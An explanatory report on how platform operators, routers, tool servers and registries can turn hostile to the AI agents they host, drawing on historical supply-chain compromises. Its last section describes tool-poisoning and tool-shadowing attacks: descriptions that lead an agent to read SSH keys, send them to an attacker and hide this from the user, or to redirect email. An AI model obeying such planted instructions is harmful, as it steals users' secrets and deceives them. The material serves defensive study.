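# When the platform operator becomes the adversary of the agents it hosts

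## What does it mean for a platform to host an agent, and what power does that give its operator?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task for a person or organisation, called the agent's principal. A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again until they pass. The model usually runs on a model company's servers, the tools may belong to other firms, and a cloud service may run the agent program. Whoever controls one of these services is a platform operator, and almost all the information an agent has about its task passes through a service that some operator controls.

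For most users this is ordinary outsourcing, and it works. It becomes dangerous when an operator turns against the principal, because the agent has no independent view of its surroundings. Computer scientists studied a version of what they came to call the malicious host problem in the 1990s, when they built "mobile agents", programs that stopped on one computer, travelled over the network and resumed on another. *Security in Large-Scale Open Distributed Multi-Agent Systems*, by Oey, Warnier and Brazier, describes this problem as hard to solve because a platform generally has full control over the agents that run on it. Today's agents rarely travel, and "hosting" now covers several different services, some of which give the operator much less than full control.

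### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works, and other agents work in much the same way. The program around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tool descriptions, some facts about the machine, such as the current folder, and the user's request. A tool description states what a tool does and lists the parameters the model needs to call it. The description of Codex's shell tool contains a name, a sentence stating that the tool runs a command and returns its output, and parameters for the command, the folder and a time limit.

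The model takes all this as input and produces either a final message for the user or a request to call a tool. It cannot execute anything itself, so the harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message. One user request can take hundreds of rounds.

The model has only the prompt to go on, so if the harness appends a line reporting that the tests passed, the model has no independent way to check. Codex also resends the full history at every round, which keeps each request self-contained but gives any service on the path to the model repeated copies of the entire job.

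Most agents now use outside tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools and data, such as a search over a company's documents. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a design in which the application running the agent opens a separate connection to each server, keeps the conversation, and passes each server only the context it needs. Model Context Protocol (2026) counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it released the protocol's current version in July.

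This isolation limits what a server can read but not what it sends back, and servers write their own tool descriptions. They can also attach labels to tools, such as "read-only". Model Context Protocol (2026) warned that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. Client software must therefore treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This rule does not settle what happens when a trusted server gets a new owner.

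A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to learn a task. In the Agent Skills format, it is a folder containing a file of instructions. At startup, the agent reads only the skill's name and a short description. When a task seems to match, it loads the full instructions and follows them, running any bundled scripts as needed. Anyone who can edit the folder can therefore change the instructions the agent follows.

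A router is a service between an agent and model providers that forwards requests and returns replies. People use routers to get one bill for many models, to pay less, or to reach models that are unavailable in their region. Setting one up can require only changing an address in the agent's configuration. The agent's encrypted connection then ends at the router. As Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, the router decrypts each request and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider, so it holds the full exchange in readable form.

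### Running the agent, or only supplying it

Hosting an agent can mean running its process. Anthropic sells this as Managed Agents, which *Scaling Managed Agents* describes as a harness that runs the agent's loop, a sandbox where the model's code executes, and a session log that records every event. Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs its Cloud Agents in virtual machines in its own cloud. According to Cursor's *Security overview*, each machine holds the cloned repository, the software it depends on, the user's configured secrets and a network connection. Cursor keeps copies of the machine's disk until 90 days pass without activity, and by default it keeps prompts, replies and tool calls indefinitely. The company states that its employees have no access to code inside the machines and that its security team monitors attempts to gain it. These commitments would bind a company that bought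 Cursor only as far as contracts and law require, and they would not bind an intruder.

Hosting can also mean only supplying tools, an environment or a route to the model while the agent's loop runs elsewhere, perhaps on the principal's own laptop. MCP servers, package registries and routers all host agents in this sense.

Running the agent's process gives an operator more power because any check on the operator would have to run in that process too. The operator writes the prompt, so it can change the principal's instructions before they reach the model. It also executes the tool calls, so it can run different ones, or run none and make up the output. The same software produces the approval request that should stop a dangerous command and the log that an investigator would later read.

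Anthropic's design shows how ordinary the access is that an operator would need to act against an agent. Its harness can transform any recorded event before passing it to the model, for routine reasons such as cheaper caching. Anthropic also keeps access tokens where the model's code cannot reach them, in some cases in a vault that the harness cannot read either. This protects well against a web page that tricks the model into looking for passwords, but Anthropic still controls the vault. Such safeguards protect an agent from other parties, but they protect it from the operator only if the operator cannot switch them off.

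A tool server has less direct control over the agent. It can return false results or insert instructions into them, but these only work if the model acts on them, and a harness on the principal's laptop can still refuse a command, ask the user or keep its own record. These limits are weak if the model follows the inserted instructions, because the agent then acts with its principal's permissions. Some local protection is also incomplete. The Codex sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails, which offers little protection if the server is malicious.

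A router doesn't run the agent's loop, but it reads the whole conversation and can write a tool call that the harness will execute as if the model had proposed it. The router can do this without persuading the model of anything, so a principal deciding whom to trust should probably rank it close to the services that run agents.

Some arrangements split the hosting between the operator and the customer. OpenAI's *Architecture* describes a service in which OpenAI always runs the harness, while the customer chooses whether the agent gets no computer, one of OpenAI's, or the customer's own. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* offers the last option to customers who want to use machines they trust. This keeps the working files on the customer's machine and lets the customer watch each command arrive. But the harness still determines which commands arrive, so OpenAI still hosts the agent even when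 the customer supplies the machine.

### One request, several operators

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to fix the failing build and install anything missing. The agent runs on the developer's laptop, calls its model through a router, and has one MCP server for searching documentation.

The harness sends the request, the instructions and the tool descriptions to the router. The router decrypts them, picks one of its accounts with a model provider and forwards them. The provider's server adds its own system message, which takes priority over the rest of the prompt, and runs the model. Its reply, a call to run the build, comes back through the router. The laptop runs the build, which fails because lodash, a common JavaScript library, is missing. The harness sends the model the error and the whole history. The model queries the documentation server for the version the project needs,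 and the server sends back a passage. The model then proposes the command `npm install lodash`. The laptop fetches the library from a registry, a public store of software packages, and the next build runs the new code with the developer's permissions. The build passes and the model writes a closing message.

Any operator along the way could have spoiled this. The router could replace the package name with a similar one belonging to a malicious package. Xie and colleagues point out that this swap gets past defences that check only which domain the software comes from. The documentation server could recommend an old version with a known security hole. The registry could serve the wrong contents under the correct name. If a cloud host had been running the agent, the host could have skipped the work and reported success. In all of these cases, the developer could see the same positive closing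 message.

The table lists what each operator could do if nobody checked. Cryptographic checks can remove some of these powers, particularly the registry's and the router's.

| Operator | Can read | Can alter | Can withhold | Can invent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent host (runs the loop) | The whole session, including instructions, code, tool results and stored secrets | The prompt, the tool calls, their results and the log | Any step, warning or approval request, or the entire run | User messages, tool results and log entries |
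| Model provider | Every prompt, with the history inside it | The system message, the model version and the reply | Replies, or access to the model | Tool calls that the harness will execute |
| Router | Everything that passes in both directions, including credentials in the text | Requests, replies and the choice of model | Requests or replies | Answers, tool calls and token counts |
| Tool server | The arguments of calls to its tools, and the data behind them | Its own tool descriptions and results | Results and error messages | False facts, instructions inside results, new tools in mid-session |
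| Package or skill registry | Which items a machine requests, and from what address | The files, unless the client compares them with a known fingerprint | Packages and security fixes | New versions, or whole packages |
| Machine that executes commands | Files, commands, outputs and any secrets present | Files and command outputs | Computing time and network access | Output from commands that never ran |

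One company often appears in several rows. Cursor's cloud service both hosts the agent and provides the machine it runs on, so a sale would give the buyer control of both. The potential harm also depends on what the agent's tools can reach. A hostile operator could do far more harm through a coding agent, whose commands run with the developer's authority, than through an agent that can only search a public catalogue.

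### The 1999 list of threats

*Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-19, is an early catalogue of these powers. It sorts threats by who attacks whom. Agents may attack platforms or each other, outsiders may attack the system, and platforms may attack the agents they run. The threats it lists from platforms are masquerade, denial of service, eavesdropping and alteration.

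In masquerade, one platform poses as another to attract agents and extract their data. Today, a router that advertises one model and delivers another practices a closely similar deception. For *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) bought access to two leading models through 20 routers and compared the answers with those of the official services. In the first round, answers from nine routers differed enough to be flagged. Changed settings or added instructions could also explain the differences, and the researchers did not identify the models behind the routers or allege malice.

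A platform commits denial of service when it ignores an agent's requests, delays them, or kills the agent without notice. Jansen and Karygiannis gave the example of a delayed stock-market order. Modern agents are easy to stall. OpenAI warns that an agent on its service can be left waiting for a result if the software that should handle a tool call is unavailable. OpenAI has accidental outages in mind, but whoever runs that software could cause one deliberately. Denial of service is also the hardest of the four threats to prevent. Xie and colleagues designed a router that hides the content of traffic from its own operator, but the operator can still make requests fail.

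Even in 1999, eavesdropping went well beyond wiretapping, because a platform can watch every instruction that an agent executes. Today, a router can scan traffic for passwords and access keys. A survey of 428 routers, cited in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), found 18 that abused credentials in transit. Jansen and Karygiannis also worried that a platform could infer private facts from whom an agent talks to. Somebody whose agent is talking to a travel agent will probably be away from home soon, which is useful information for a burglar. The current version of MCP puts the name of each tool in a header so that gateways can direct traffic without parsing the message, which also lets a gateway learn something about the principal's business from the header alone.

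Alteration means changing an agent's code, internal state or messages, for example by turning "sell" into "buy". The router that swaps a package name in an install command does this. The altered command is well formed, and the agent never sees the original.

NIST withdrew the publication on 1 August 2018, noting that technology had become significantly more complex than the environment the publication described. Parts of it have aged. The agents it describes carry their code from machine to machine, and much of the text covers ways to sign that code or to prove which machines an agent visited. It also treats "the platform" as one entity, but a single build request now passes through several operators with different powers.

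The biggest change, though, is in how much harm messages can do. Jansen and Karygiannis reasoned that a malicious platform can do an agent more harm than another agent can, because the other agent can only send it messages. But messages can be enough to harm a program that takes instructions in ordinary language. A tool server can redirect such an agent without touching its code.

They wrote that an agent is "completely susceptible" to its platform and cannot prevent the platform's malicious behaviour, though it may detect some of it, so most countermeasures of the 1990s aimed at detection. This central judgement has held up for any service that runs the agent's loop. They also noted that most agent systems assumed an agent could trust the home platform where it starts to behave without malice. A change of control, meaning the transfer of a platform, domain, package or signing key to a new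 owner, can break that assumption without any change to the agent's code.

### Who counts as a hostile operator

An operator is hostile when it uses its position against the principal. Several other problems look similar in an agent's transcript but call for different responses.

A malicious web page or email can carry text that an agent mistakes for instructions. This attack, known as prompt injection, works because language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in something they read. But the attacker controls only that page or email, and cannot see the rest of the conversation or rewrite the agent's tools. The operator runs the usual defences, so an operator that attacks the agents it hosts also controls what is meant to protect them. Cursor, for example, lets customers restrict where its agents may send data, and it can strip secrets from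 transcripts.

With a hostile user, the roles are reversed. The user wants the agent to do damage or break into the platform, and the operator's restrictions protect everyone else. This is a reason not to build agents that suspect every restriction their platform imposes, because a hostile user could exploit that suspicion.

The hardest distinction is between a hostile operator and one that merely wants to make money. Routers convert formats, reuse stored replies, and switch to a fallback model. Wu and colleagues accept that all of this can be normal service, provided the customer has agreed to any fallback. They also found five relays that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) than the official service did for identical requests. The surplus could come from instructions the relays added or from inflated counts, and a customer cannot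 tell which from outside.

Disclosure helps to separate the cases, as does checking whether the operator follows an explicit instruction. Four of the relays returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off. This clearly breached the request, but it did not recur when the researchers retested about two weeks later, and a bug would explain it as well as bad intent would.

A platform can come to have a hostile operator in three ways: it was designed dishonestly, someone broke into it, or it was sold. Oey and colleagues warned of the first, writing that malicious parties can start platforms to eavesdrop on agents or manipulate them. Such a platform has no earlier honest period to compare its conduct with, and its owner may behave well for a long time to attract users.

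An intruder can take control of a platform even if its owner has no bad intent. Wu and colleagues point to a flaw in LiteLLM, a program for running routers, that could expose the credentials it holds even where the operator meant to forward everything correctly. Since the operator is whoever controls the service, a successful intruder is the operator until the intrusion ends. However, the intruder may control only part of the system, and the rightful owner has good reason to end the intrusion once they discover it.

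When a platform is sold, the buyer lawfully acquires its domain, signing keys and installed users together, so there may be no owner left with a reason to raise the alarm. Software that connects to the same address and verifies the same keys will not detect the change, and people who approved the service years earlier may never learn that it was sold.

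## How have trusted intermediaries turned hostile after a sale or a break-in?

Most of the well-documented cases come from the web, where sites depended on other people's code long before agents existed. A website that loads a script from an outside server accepts whatever that server sends each time, as an agent does when it calls a remote tool. Plugins and browser extensions are more like skills and packages, because the user installs a copy that the publisher can later replace with an update. Agent platforms also change hands, as Moltbook, a social network for agents, has done, but the best-documented hostile purchases involved older software.

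### polyfill.io

A polyfill is JavaScript that gives an older browser a feature it lacks. The service at polyfill.io, which the Financial Times originally developed and supported, checked each visitor's browser and sent only the polyfills it needed. Site owners linked to the service in their pages, and every visitor's browser then fetched a script from polyfill.io and ran it as part of the site.

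In February 2024 a company called Funnull bought the domain, along with the project's account on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Funnull ran a content delivery network, which keeps copies of files on servers around the world so that pages load faster. The press called the company Chinese, and the US government later said it was based in the Philippines.

Warnings came within weeks. On 25 February, Andrew Betts, who created the service, told site owners to remove it immediately (TechSpot, 2024). He had never owned the domain and had no influence over its sale, so he could do little more than post a public warning. Cloudflare, a large network company, set up its own copy of the service and urged sites to switch. ITPro's *Millions of sites could've been exposed* (2024) quotes Cloudflare's engineers, who reasoned that every site with the old link now depended on Funnull to keep the code safe,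 and that if Funnull altered the code, all of those sites would be compromised at once.

Four months later, many sites still had the link. Some owners had probably added it years earlier and forgotten it, and nothing in their own software had changed to remind them. On 25 June, Sansec, a security firm that works for online shops, published evidence that the warnings had been right. Its *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024) reported that the domain was injecting malware into pages on more than 100,000 sites, including those of the journal archive JSTOR, the software company Intuit and the World Economic Forum.

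The malware that Sansec decoded sent people on phones to a sports betting site through googie-anaiytics.com, a domain that imitated Google's analytics service. It used selective activation, which means misbehaving only for chosen targets or under chosen conditions so that auditors see normal service. Phone users who arrived by a link from another site always qualified for the redirect. Most others had a 10% chance for most of the day, rising to 20% between four and seven in the morning. The script left alone any visitor whose browser held an administrator's cookie. If the page used a known analytics service, the script waited two seconds before acting, presumably to stay out of the site's statistics. A second script from the imitation domain had to confirm the redirect, which would have let the attackers make further exceptions from their own server.

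A site owner investigating a complaint would probably have opened the site on a desktop computer or logged in as its administrator, and would have found nothing wrong either way. Sansec also found that the server generated the script from the headers of each request, so two people who asked for the same file could receive different code. The honest service had always varied its output in this way, so nobody expected two copies to match. Willison explained in *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024) that this variation made browser hash checks unsuitable for the service.

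SecurityWeek's *Polyfill Domain Shut Down as Owner Disputes Accusations of Malicious Activity* (2024) reports that several weeks before Sansec's report, users had posted on the project's GitHub page about malicious behaviour. Funnull, which by then also controlled the page, deleted the posts.

After Sansec published its findings, Google blocked adverts for online shops that used the domain, and Cloudflare rewrote links to the domain on sites it serves. Namecheap, the domain's registrar, suspended it within about two days. Funnull called the accusations "malicious defamation" and argued that it posed no risk because all its content was statically cached. That claim is hard to reconcile with Sansec's observation that the server tailored scripts to individual requests.

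Sansec estimated that the attack reached over 100,000 sites, while Cloudflare suggested tens of millions. Censys' *Polyfill.io Supply Chain Attack* (2024), from a company that scans the public internet, found 384,773 hosts still linking to the service on 2 July, after the suspension. About 237,700 of them were in the network of one hosting company, Hetzner. A host is a server rather than a website, so the Censys figure is not quite comparable with the other two, and all three measure exposure rather than the number of people the script redirected. Because so many links remained in place, anyone who later gained control of the domain could have supplied scripts to pages on those hosts.

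Whoever ran polyfill.io had probably served malicious code from another domain before. A maintainer of the project accidentally published a key to the Cloudflare account behind it, and researchers who examined the key found that the same account managed four other domains. Someone had complained about one of these, bootcss.com, on a Chinese developer forum on 20 June 2023, eight months before Funnull bought polyfill.io. The post described a server that returned malicious code only to phones arriving from particular pages. The code discussed there also contained a function with the same unusual name as one in the polyfill.io malware. Censys saw no such signs at the other three domains. Even a careful customer could hardly have used this evidence in February 2024, because the connection between the domains became public only when the key leaked.

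In May 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned Funnull and Liu Lizhi, one of its administrators, mainly for supplying infrastructure to investment scams that had cost American victims more than $200 million. The press release, *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*, adds that in 2024 Funnull bought a repository of code used by web developers and altered it to redirect visitors to scam and gambling sites. The release does not name polyfill.io, but the description fits. An FBI alert issued the same day, *Infrastructure Used to Manage Domains Related to Cryptocurrency Investment Fraud Scams* (2025), links Funnull to over 332,000 domains but covers only the scams.

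The network behind Funnull seems to have changed its names more than its business after the sanctions. *Post-Sanction Persistence* (2026), by Silent Push, a company that tracks criminal infrastructure, describes how the network continued through new firms with clean branding. One of them, Bole CDN, advertised 10,000 clients since 2015, although its domain dated from March 2025. A platform owner who checked a prospective buyer against the sanctions list would not have found that name.

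Outsiders who knew Funnull's name may still not have known who controlled polyfill.io. *How One Infostealer Infection Solved a Global Supply Chain Mystery*, from the security company Hudson Rock, examines data from a computer infected with password-stealing malware in August 2024. The computer held a login for Funnull's internal systems and the password to the Cloudflare account for polyfill.io. It also held messages from 10 June 2024, two weeks before Sansec's report, in which a manager complained that the polyfill script was not showing and needed fixing. Hudson Rock concludes that the computer's user was a North Korean operative working for Funnull. The passwords and messages are strong evidence that this person helped to run the attack. The evidence linking the user to the North Korean state is less direct, such as the user's habit of translating both English and Chinese messages into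 Korean.

### Essential Plugin

People objected at once when a known company bought polyfill.io, but the sale of Essential Plugin attracted hardly any attention. Essential Plugin was a small business with more than 30 free plugins for WordPress, the software behind roughly 43% of all websites. The plugins did modest jobs, such as showing a countdown timer or a row of customer testimonials. Three developers in India had built up the collection since about 2015. By late 2024 their revenue had fallen by 35–45%, and one of them put the business up for sale on Flippa, a marketplace for online businesses.

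In *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor* (2026), Anchor Hosting's founder, Austin Ginder, reconstructs what happened next. Early in 2025 a buyer known only as "Kris" bought the plugins for a six-figure sum. Ginder notes that the buyer's background in search optimisation, cryptocurrency and online gambling marketing was public. In May the new owner opened an account on WordPress.org, the official plugin directory, and the original developers made their last changes.

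The new account's first change to the code, on 8 August 2025, added the backdoor. The release notes for version 2.6.7 listed only a compatibility check, but the release also added 191 lines to a module that had for years collected usage statistics from sites that opted in. The new lines fetched data from the plugin company's server and let that data determine which function the website would run and with what inputs. This gave whoever ran the server control over every site with the plugin. The Next Web's *Someone bought 30 WordPress plugins and planted backdoors in all of them* (2026) places the backdoor before Flippa's July case study of the sale, but it also dates the release to 8 August, and the code history that Ginder traced supports August.

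The backdoor did nothing for eight months. Then, on 5 and 6 April 2026, the server began sending out a payload. Ginder used one customer's daily backups to work out when that site was infected. Its main configuration file grew from 3,345 bytes early on 6 April to 9,540 bytes a day later, and further checks narrowed the time to a window of under seven hours. The added code showed spam links and fake pages only to Googlebot, the program that collects pages for Google's search index, while the site's owner and visitors saw the usual pages. The code found its control server by looking up an address stored on the Ethereum blockchain, so the attacker could move to a new domain whenever someone shut down the old one.

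WordPress.org permanently closed all 31 of the author's plugins on 7 April and forced an update onto affected sites the next day. The update disabled the backdoor but left the configuration files unchanged, so infected sites kept serving spam until someone cleaned them by hand. InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* (2026) credits Ginder with discovering the attack. But his own account starts with a customer who had seen a warning from WordPress.org's plugin team, which had evidently found the attack first.

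The published numbers differ mostly because they count different things. More than 30 plugins changed hands, WordPress.org closed 31, and Ginder's advice to site managers covers 26, at least one of which did not contain the backdoor module. InfoQ puts the combined installations at 400,000, which is consistent with Ginder's figure of hundreds of thousands. A site running three of the plugins is counted three times in a combined total, so the number of websites was smaller. Neither figure counts the sites that received the payload in April. Ginder found 12 of the plugins across 22 of his customers' sites.

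This method dates back to at least 2017, when a buyer using the name "Daley Tias" paid $15,000 for Display Widgets, a WordPress plugin with 200,000 installations, and filled its users' sites with spam for payday loans. The same buyer went on to compromise at least nine plugins. A week before reporting on Essential Plugin, Ginder had described a similar attack through Widget Logic, another plugin with a new owner. Software can also change hands without a sale. InfoQ gives the example of event-stream, a JavaScript package whose author handed it in 2018 to a volunteer, who then added code to steal Bitcoin.

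The eight quiet months matter most to anyone deciding how far to trust a platform after a sale. Customers who watched the plugins' behaviour through the autumn and winter would have found nothing wrong and might reasonably have relaxed, but they could have found 191 unexplained lines in the first release under the new owner, in code presented as a compatibility check. WordPress.org reviews new plugins but not changes of owner, so nobody had the job of reading those lines.

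### Browser extensions

Reading the code would have helped less in the case of QuickLens, a Chrome browser extension. Many extensions can read and change every page the user opens, so they could alter what an agent using the same browser sees.

The QuickLens extension let people use Google Lens to search for whatever was on their screen. The Hacker News (2026) reports that its developer published it in October 2025 and listed it for sale two days later on ExtensionHub, a marketplace for extensions. The owner named in Google's store changed on 1 February 2026. On 17 February the new owner sent a hostile update to about 7,000 users.

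The extension kept doing its original job, but it also began to remove the security headers that websites use to block outside code. Every five minutes it contacted a remote server for new JavaScript, which it stored and then ran on each page by attaching it to an invisible image. John Tuckner of Annex Security, who analysed the update, said the malicious code never appeared in the extension's own files. An inspector would have found only a function that created images and the code for fetching instructions. Those instructions could change from one day to the next, and they could vary by victim because the extension also reported the user's country, browser and operating system.

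Underhill reported in *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Push ClickFix Malware* (2026) that Google had removed QuickLens from its store by 2 March. The hostile version had therefore been out for less than two weeks.

ShotBird, a screenshot tool by the same developer, had only 800 users. Google had given it a "Featured" badge in January 2025, and the extension still benefited from that endorsement when it passed to another developer in February 2026. The new version displayed a false notice that Chrome needed updating. Windows users who followed the instructions ran a command that installed malware, which let the attackers collect passwords and anything else the victims typed. monxresearch-sec, the researcher who documented the attack, calls the transfer "apparent" because the evidence is a new developer address rather than a contract. The two extensions contacted control servers of the same design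 and used similar tricks, so the same attacker was probably behind both. ShotBird was still in the store when The Hacker News wrote about it in March.

Neither sale proves wrongdoing by the original developer, who had been offering software openly on a public marketplace. But such marketplaces let an attacker buy a working product along with its reviews, its badge and the ability to send updates to every user. Years earlier, in 2017, a new owner had turned Particle, an extension for customising YouTube, into adware.

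The harm can also spread to people who never installed the extension. Krebs on Security (2020) traced malicious code on a health insurer's website to an employee who had edited the site in a browser with Page Ruler installed. Page Ruler, an extension that measured objects on a web page, had some 400,000 downloads, and its developer had sold it a few years earlier. It added code to the page while the employee was editing, and the insurer published that code with the page. A coding agent could similarly pass on a hostile tool's changes by saving them into a project that other people use.

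### Break-ins

A break-in can give an attacker the same powers as a purchase would. The clearest example from an agent platform is Smithery, which runs a directory of MCP servers and hosts many of them on its own machines. In June 2025, researchers at the security company GitGuardian got in and found that one careless setting exposed the whole service.

To have Smithery host a server, an author supplied a code repository with a configuration file. One line of the file named the folder to build the server from, and Smithery did not check that this folder was inside the repository. The researchers entered two dots, which mean "the folder above" in file paths. Smithery's build machine then copied its own home folder into their server, where their code could read it. One of the copied files contained an access token for Fly.io, the cloud company whose machines ran Smithery's servers.

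Smithery needed that token only to store finished server images, but the token also gave control of the machines. The researchers could use it to list 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers and the rest parts of Smithery's own infrastructure, and to run commands on them with full administrator rights. To demonstrate this, they recorded one server's traffic and captured a key that a customer's software had sent to it.

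An attacker with that token could have controlled more than 3,000 tool servers at once and collected their customers' keys. GitGuardian notes that most of the servers relied on long-lived keys, which a thief can keep using until someone replaces them.

GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June, three days after first finding it. Smithery acknowledged the report the same day, replaced the exposed token on 14 June and finished the repair on 15 June. GitGuardian says no evidence of exploitation was found. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the token was a genuine credential, and anyone else's use of it can be hard to distinguish from Smithery's own.

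In March 2026, attackers did get malicious code into agent infrastructure by publishing compromised versions of LiteLLM, the router software mentioned earlier. Many organisations run LiteLLM themselves, partly to avoid sending their prompts through a stranger's router, but they still have to trust whoever can publish its next version.

*North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack. Between 00:21 and 03:20 UTC on 31 March, an attacker added a malicious component to two releases of axios, a popular JavaScript package for making web requests. Even a three-hour window can expose coding agents, because they install packages at all hours, often without anyone watching.

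Attackers also broke into the suppliers of two WordPress plugins in 2026. In April, intruders took over the update system of the company behind Smart Slider 3 Pro, in the same week that WordPress.org closed the Essential Plugin collection. The Next Web reports that the plugin had more than 800,000 installations and that the hostile version was available for about six hours. Only sites that updated in that time received it, so there were probably far fewer victims than installations.

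The break-in at ShapedPlugin lasted longer. *PSA* (2026), from the WordPress security company Wordfence, found that the attackers had added a backdoor only to some of the firm's paid plugins, although they seem to have had access to the free ones too. They may have feared the malware scanning on WordPress.org, or wanted richer victims. Paying customers installed the backdoor through the official update system. It stole their passwords and the secrets used to generate their two-factor login codes, and its first component deleted itself after use. The attackers added it to one plugin, Real Testimonials Pro, on 21 May. A customer noticed an infection on 10 June, and the official system was still distributing the infected version on 12 June.

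### How a sale differs from a break-in

Smithery and ShapedPlugin both responded when outsiders reported a problem, though ShapedPlugin took longer. After Funnull bought polyfill.io, users' complaints about the company went to Funnull itself, which deleted them.

The former owner may be willing to warn users but has usually lost the means to reach them. Betts had a clear message and a following among web developers, but over 100,000 sites still loaded the script four months later. The sellers of Essential Plugin had given up the account through which they could have reached their users. In all three of the best-documented sales, a company one level above the platform stopped the attack: Namecheap for polyfill.io, WordPress.org for Essential Plugin and Google for QuickLens. When an agent connects directly to a tool server at a company's own address, the only company above that server may be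 the domain registrar, which does not inspect what the server sends.

Valid credentials helped the attacker in every case, but an owner who discovers a break-in can cancel them. Smithery replaced its token within a day of learning of the problem. After a sale, nobody is left to cancel them on the users' behalf. Signing keys usually pass to the buyer too, so if Essential Plugin had signed its releases, the backdoor would probably have carried a valid signature.

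Break-ins also tended to end sooner, within hours for axios and Smart Slider, but these cases don't establish a rule. ShapedPlugin's attackers went unnoticed in one product for about three weeks, longer than the hostile version of QuickLens lasted. Popularity probably matters too, since many more people examine a new release of axios than of a countdown timer. The buyer of Essential Plugin also chose to wait, whereas an intruder who expects the owner to discover the break-in eventually has less reason to wait.

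We know about all of these cases because somebody caught them, so we can't use them to estimate what share of acquisitions turn hostile. Many small software businesses are sold without incident, and nobody reports on those sales. Some hostile owners may be missing too. Outsiders can detect redirects to betting sites or search results filled with spam, but they might never discover that a new owner quietly copied the data passing through a platform or misled a single valuable customer. The durations are skewed in the same way, because the longest-running attacks may not have been found yet.

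| Case | How the attacker got control | Who could have warned users | How long it went unnoticed | Did valid credentials or signatures help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| polyfill.io (2024) | Purchase | The original author and Cloudflare, who both did; the new owner deleted complaints | At most four months after the sale; users complained several weeks before Sansec's report | Yes: the buyer owned the domain and the GitHub account |
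| Essential Plugin (2025–26) | Purchase | WordPress.org, which did so after the payload went out | Eight months from planting, one or two days from activation | Yes: the buyer had the right to publish updates |
| QuickLens (2026) | Purchase | Google, whose store listed the new owner | Less than two weeks | Yes: the store delivered the update to existing users |
| Smithery (2025) | Flaw found by researchers | Smithery | No hostile code known; complete repair two days after the report | Yes: a genuine token with too many rights |
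| axios (2026) | Break-in | The package's maintainers and the npm registry | About three hours | Yes: the hostile releases appeared under the package's own name |
| Smart Slider 3 Pro (2026) | Break-in | The plugin's maker | About six hours | Yes: the official update system delivered the code |
| ShapedPlugin (2026) | Break-in | The plugins' maker | About three weeks in Real Testimonials Pro | Yes: the official system for licensed customers delivered the code |

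## Why can a tool description steer an agent, and what if it changes after approval?

An agent's model reads the description of every connected tool as part of its prompt, so the operator of a tool server can sometimes steer the agent with a few sentences of English. In comparison, the buyer of Essential Plugin needed 191 lines of code to gain control of its users' websites.

In practice, the main reader of a tool description is the model, although the *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification (2026) defines descriptions as "human-readable" and developers write them as documentation. The model uses descriptions to decide which tool to call and what to put in each parameter, so it has to follow them to some extent. An honest description may tell the model to write dates in a certain format, or to run a search before making a booking. An instruction to read a certain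 file first looks much the same, so a malicious description works as a form of prompt injection.

The model reads a tool's full description, but the user often sees only its name and a short summary. This lets an attacker write a description that carries hidden instructions, changes how the agent uses other tools, or persuades the agent to pick one tool over its rivals.

### Hidden instructions

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named the first of these attacks tool poisoning. The security company built a tool that added two numbers. Its description began with a normal sentence, followed by instructions for the model to read two files on the user's computer before every use and pass their contents in a parameter called "sidenote". One file held the settings for the user's other MCP servers, which often include passwords. The other was an SSH key, which lets its holder log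 in to other machines. The description also included instructions to keep the user occupied with an explanation of the mathematics of addition and not to mention the files.

Invariant Labs connected this tool to Cursor and asked the agent for a sum. The agent read the files and sent them to the server. Cursor did ask the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed little more than the tool's name, and even its expanded view left out the stolen key. The server's control over the parameter list also mattered, because the agent needed a free-text field to send the data, and a legitimate addition tool would have no need for one.

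The current specification recommends, but does not require, that clients show users a tool's inputs before calling it and let them refuse. Even a complete display helps only if the user reads it, and a coding agent can make hundreds of calls for one request.

### Changing how other tools work

That theft worked only if the agent called the addition tool. Invariant Labs removed this requirement in a second experiment, which connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent emails and a malicious one that offered another addition tool. Its description contained the false claim that the email tool had to send every message to a particular address or the application would crash. When the user asked the agent to email somebody else, the agent sent the message to the attacker.

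This attack, known as tool shadowing, bypasses the isolation between MCP servers because the client puts both servers' descriptions into the same prompt. The log would contain a single call to the trusted email tool, with the wrong address among its arguments.

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often models act on such descriptions. They built 1,348 test cases from 353 tools on 45 real MCP servers. In each case, the model received one server's genuine tools, an extra tool with a poisoned description, and an ordinary request. An attack counted as successful only if the model tried to carry out the harmful action with a genuine tool, so the poisoned tool never ran.

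The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings. The highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini, and the lowest was 5.1%, for a mid-sized Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode switched off. The most effective descriptions changed one parameter of an action the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email, and succeeded 46.7% of the time. Descriptions that presented a tool as something useful, such as a clock, but required the model to read a private file before using it succeeded 36.7% of the time. Descriptions that set a rule for a whole class of actions, such as reading a key before any file operation, succeeded 26.7% of the time. A changed parameter is probably harder for a model to notice because the action still matches the request.

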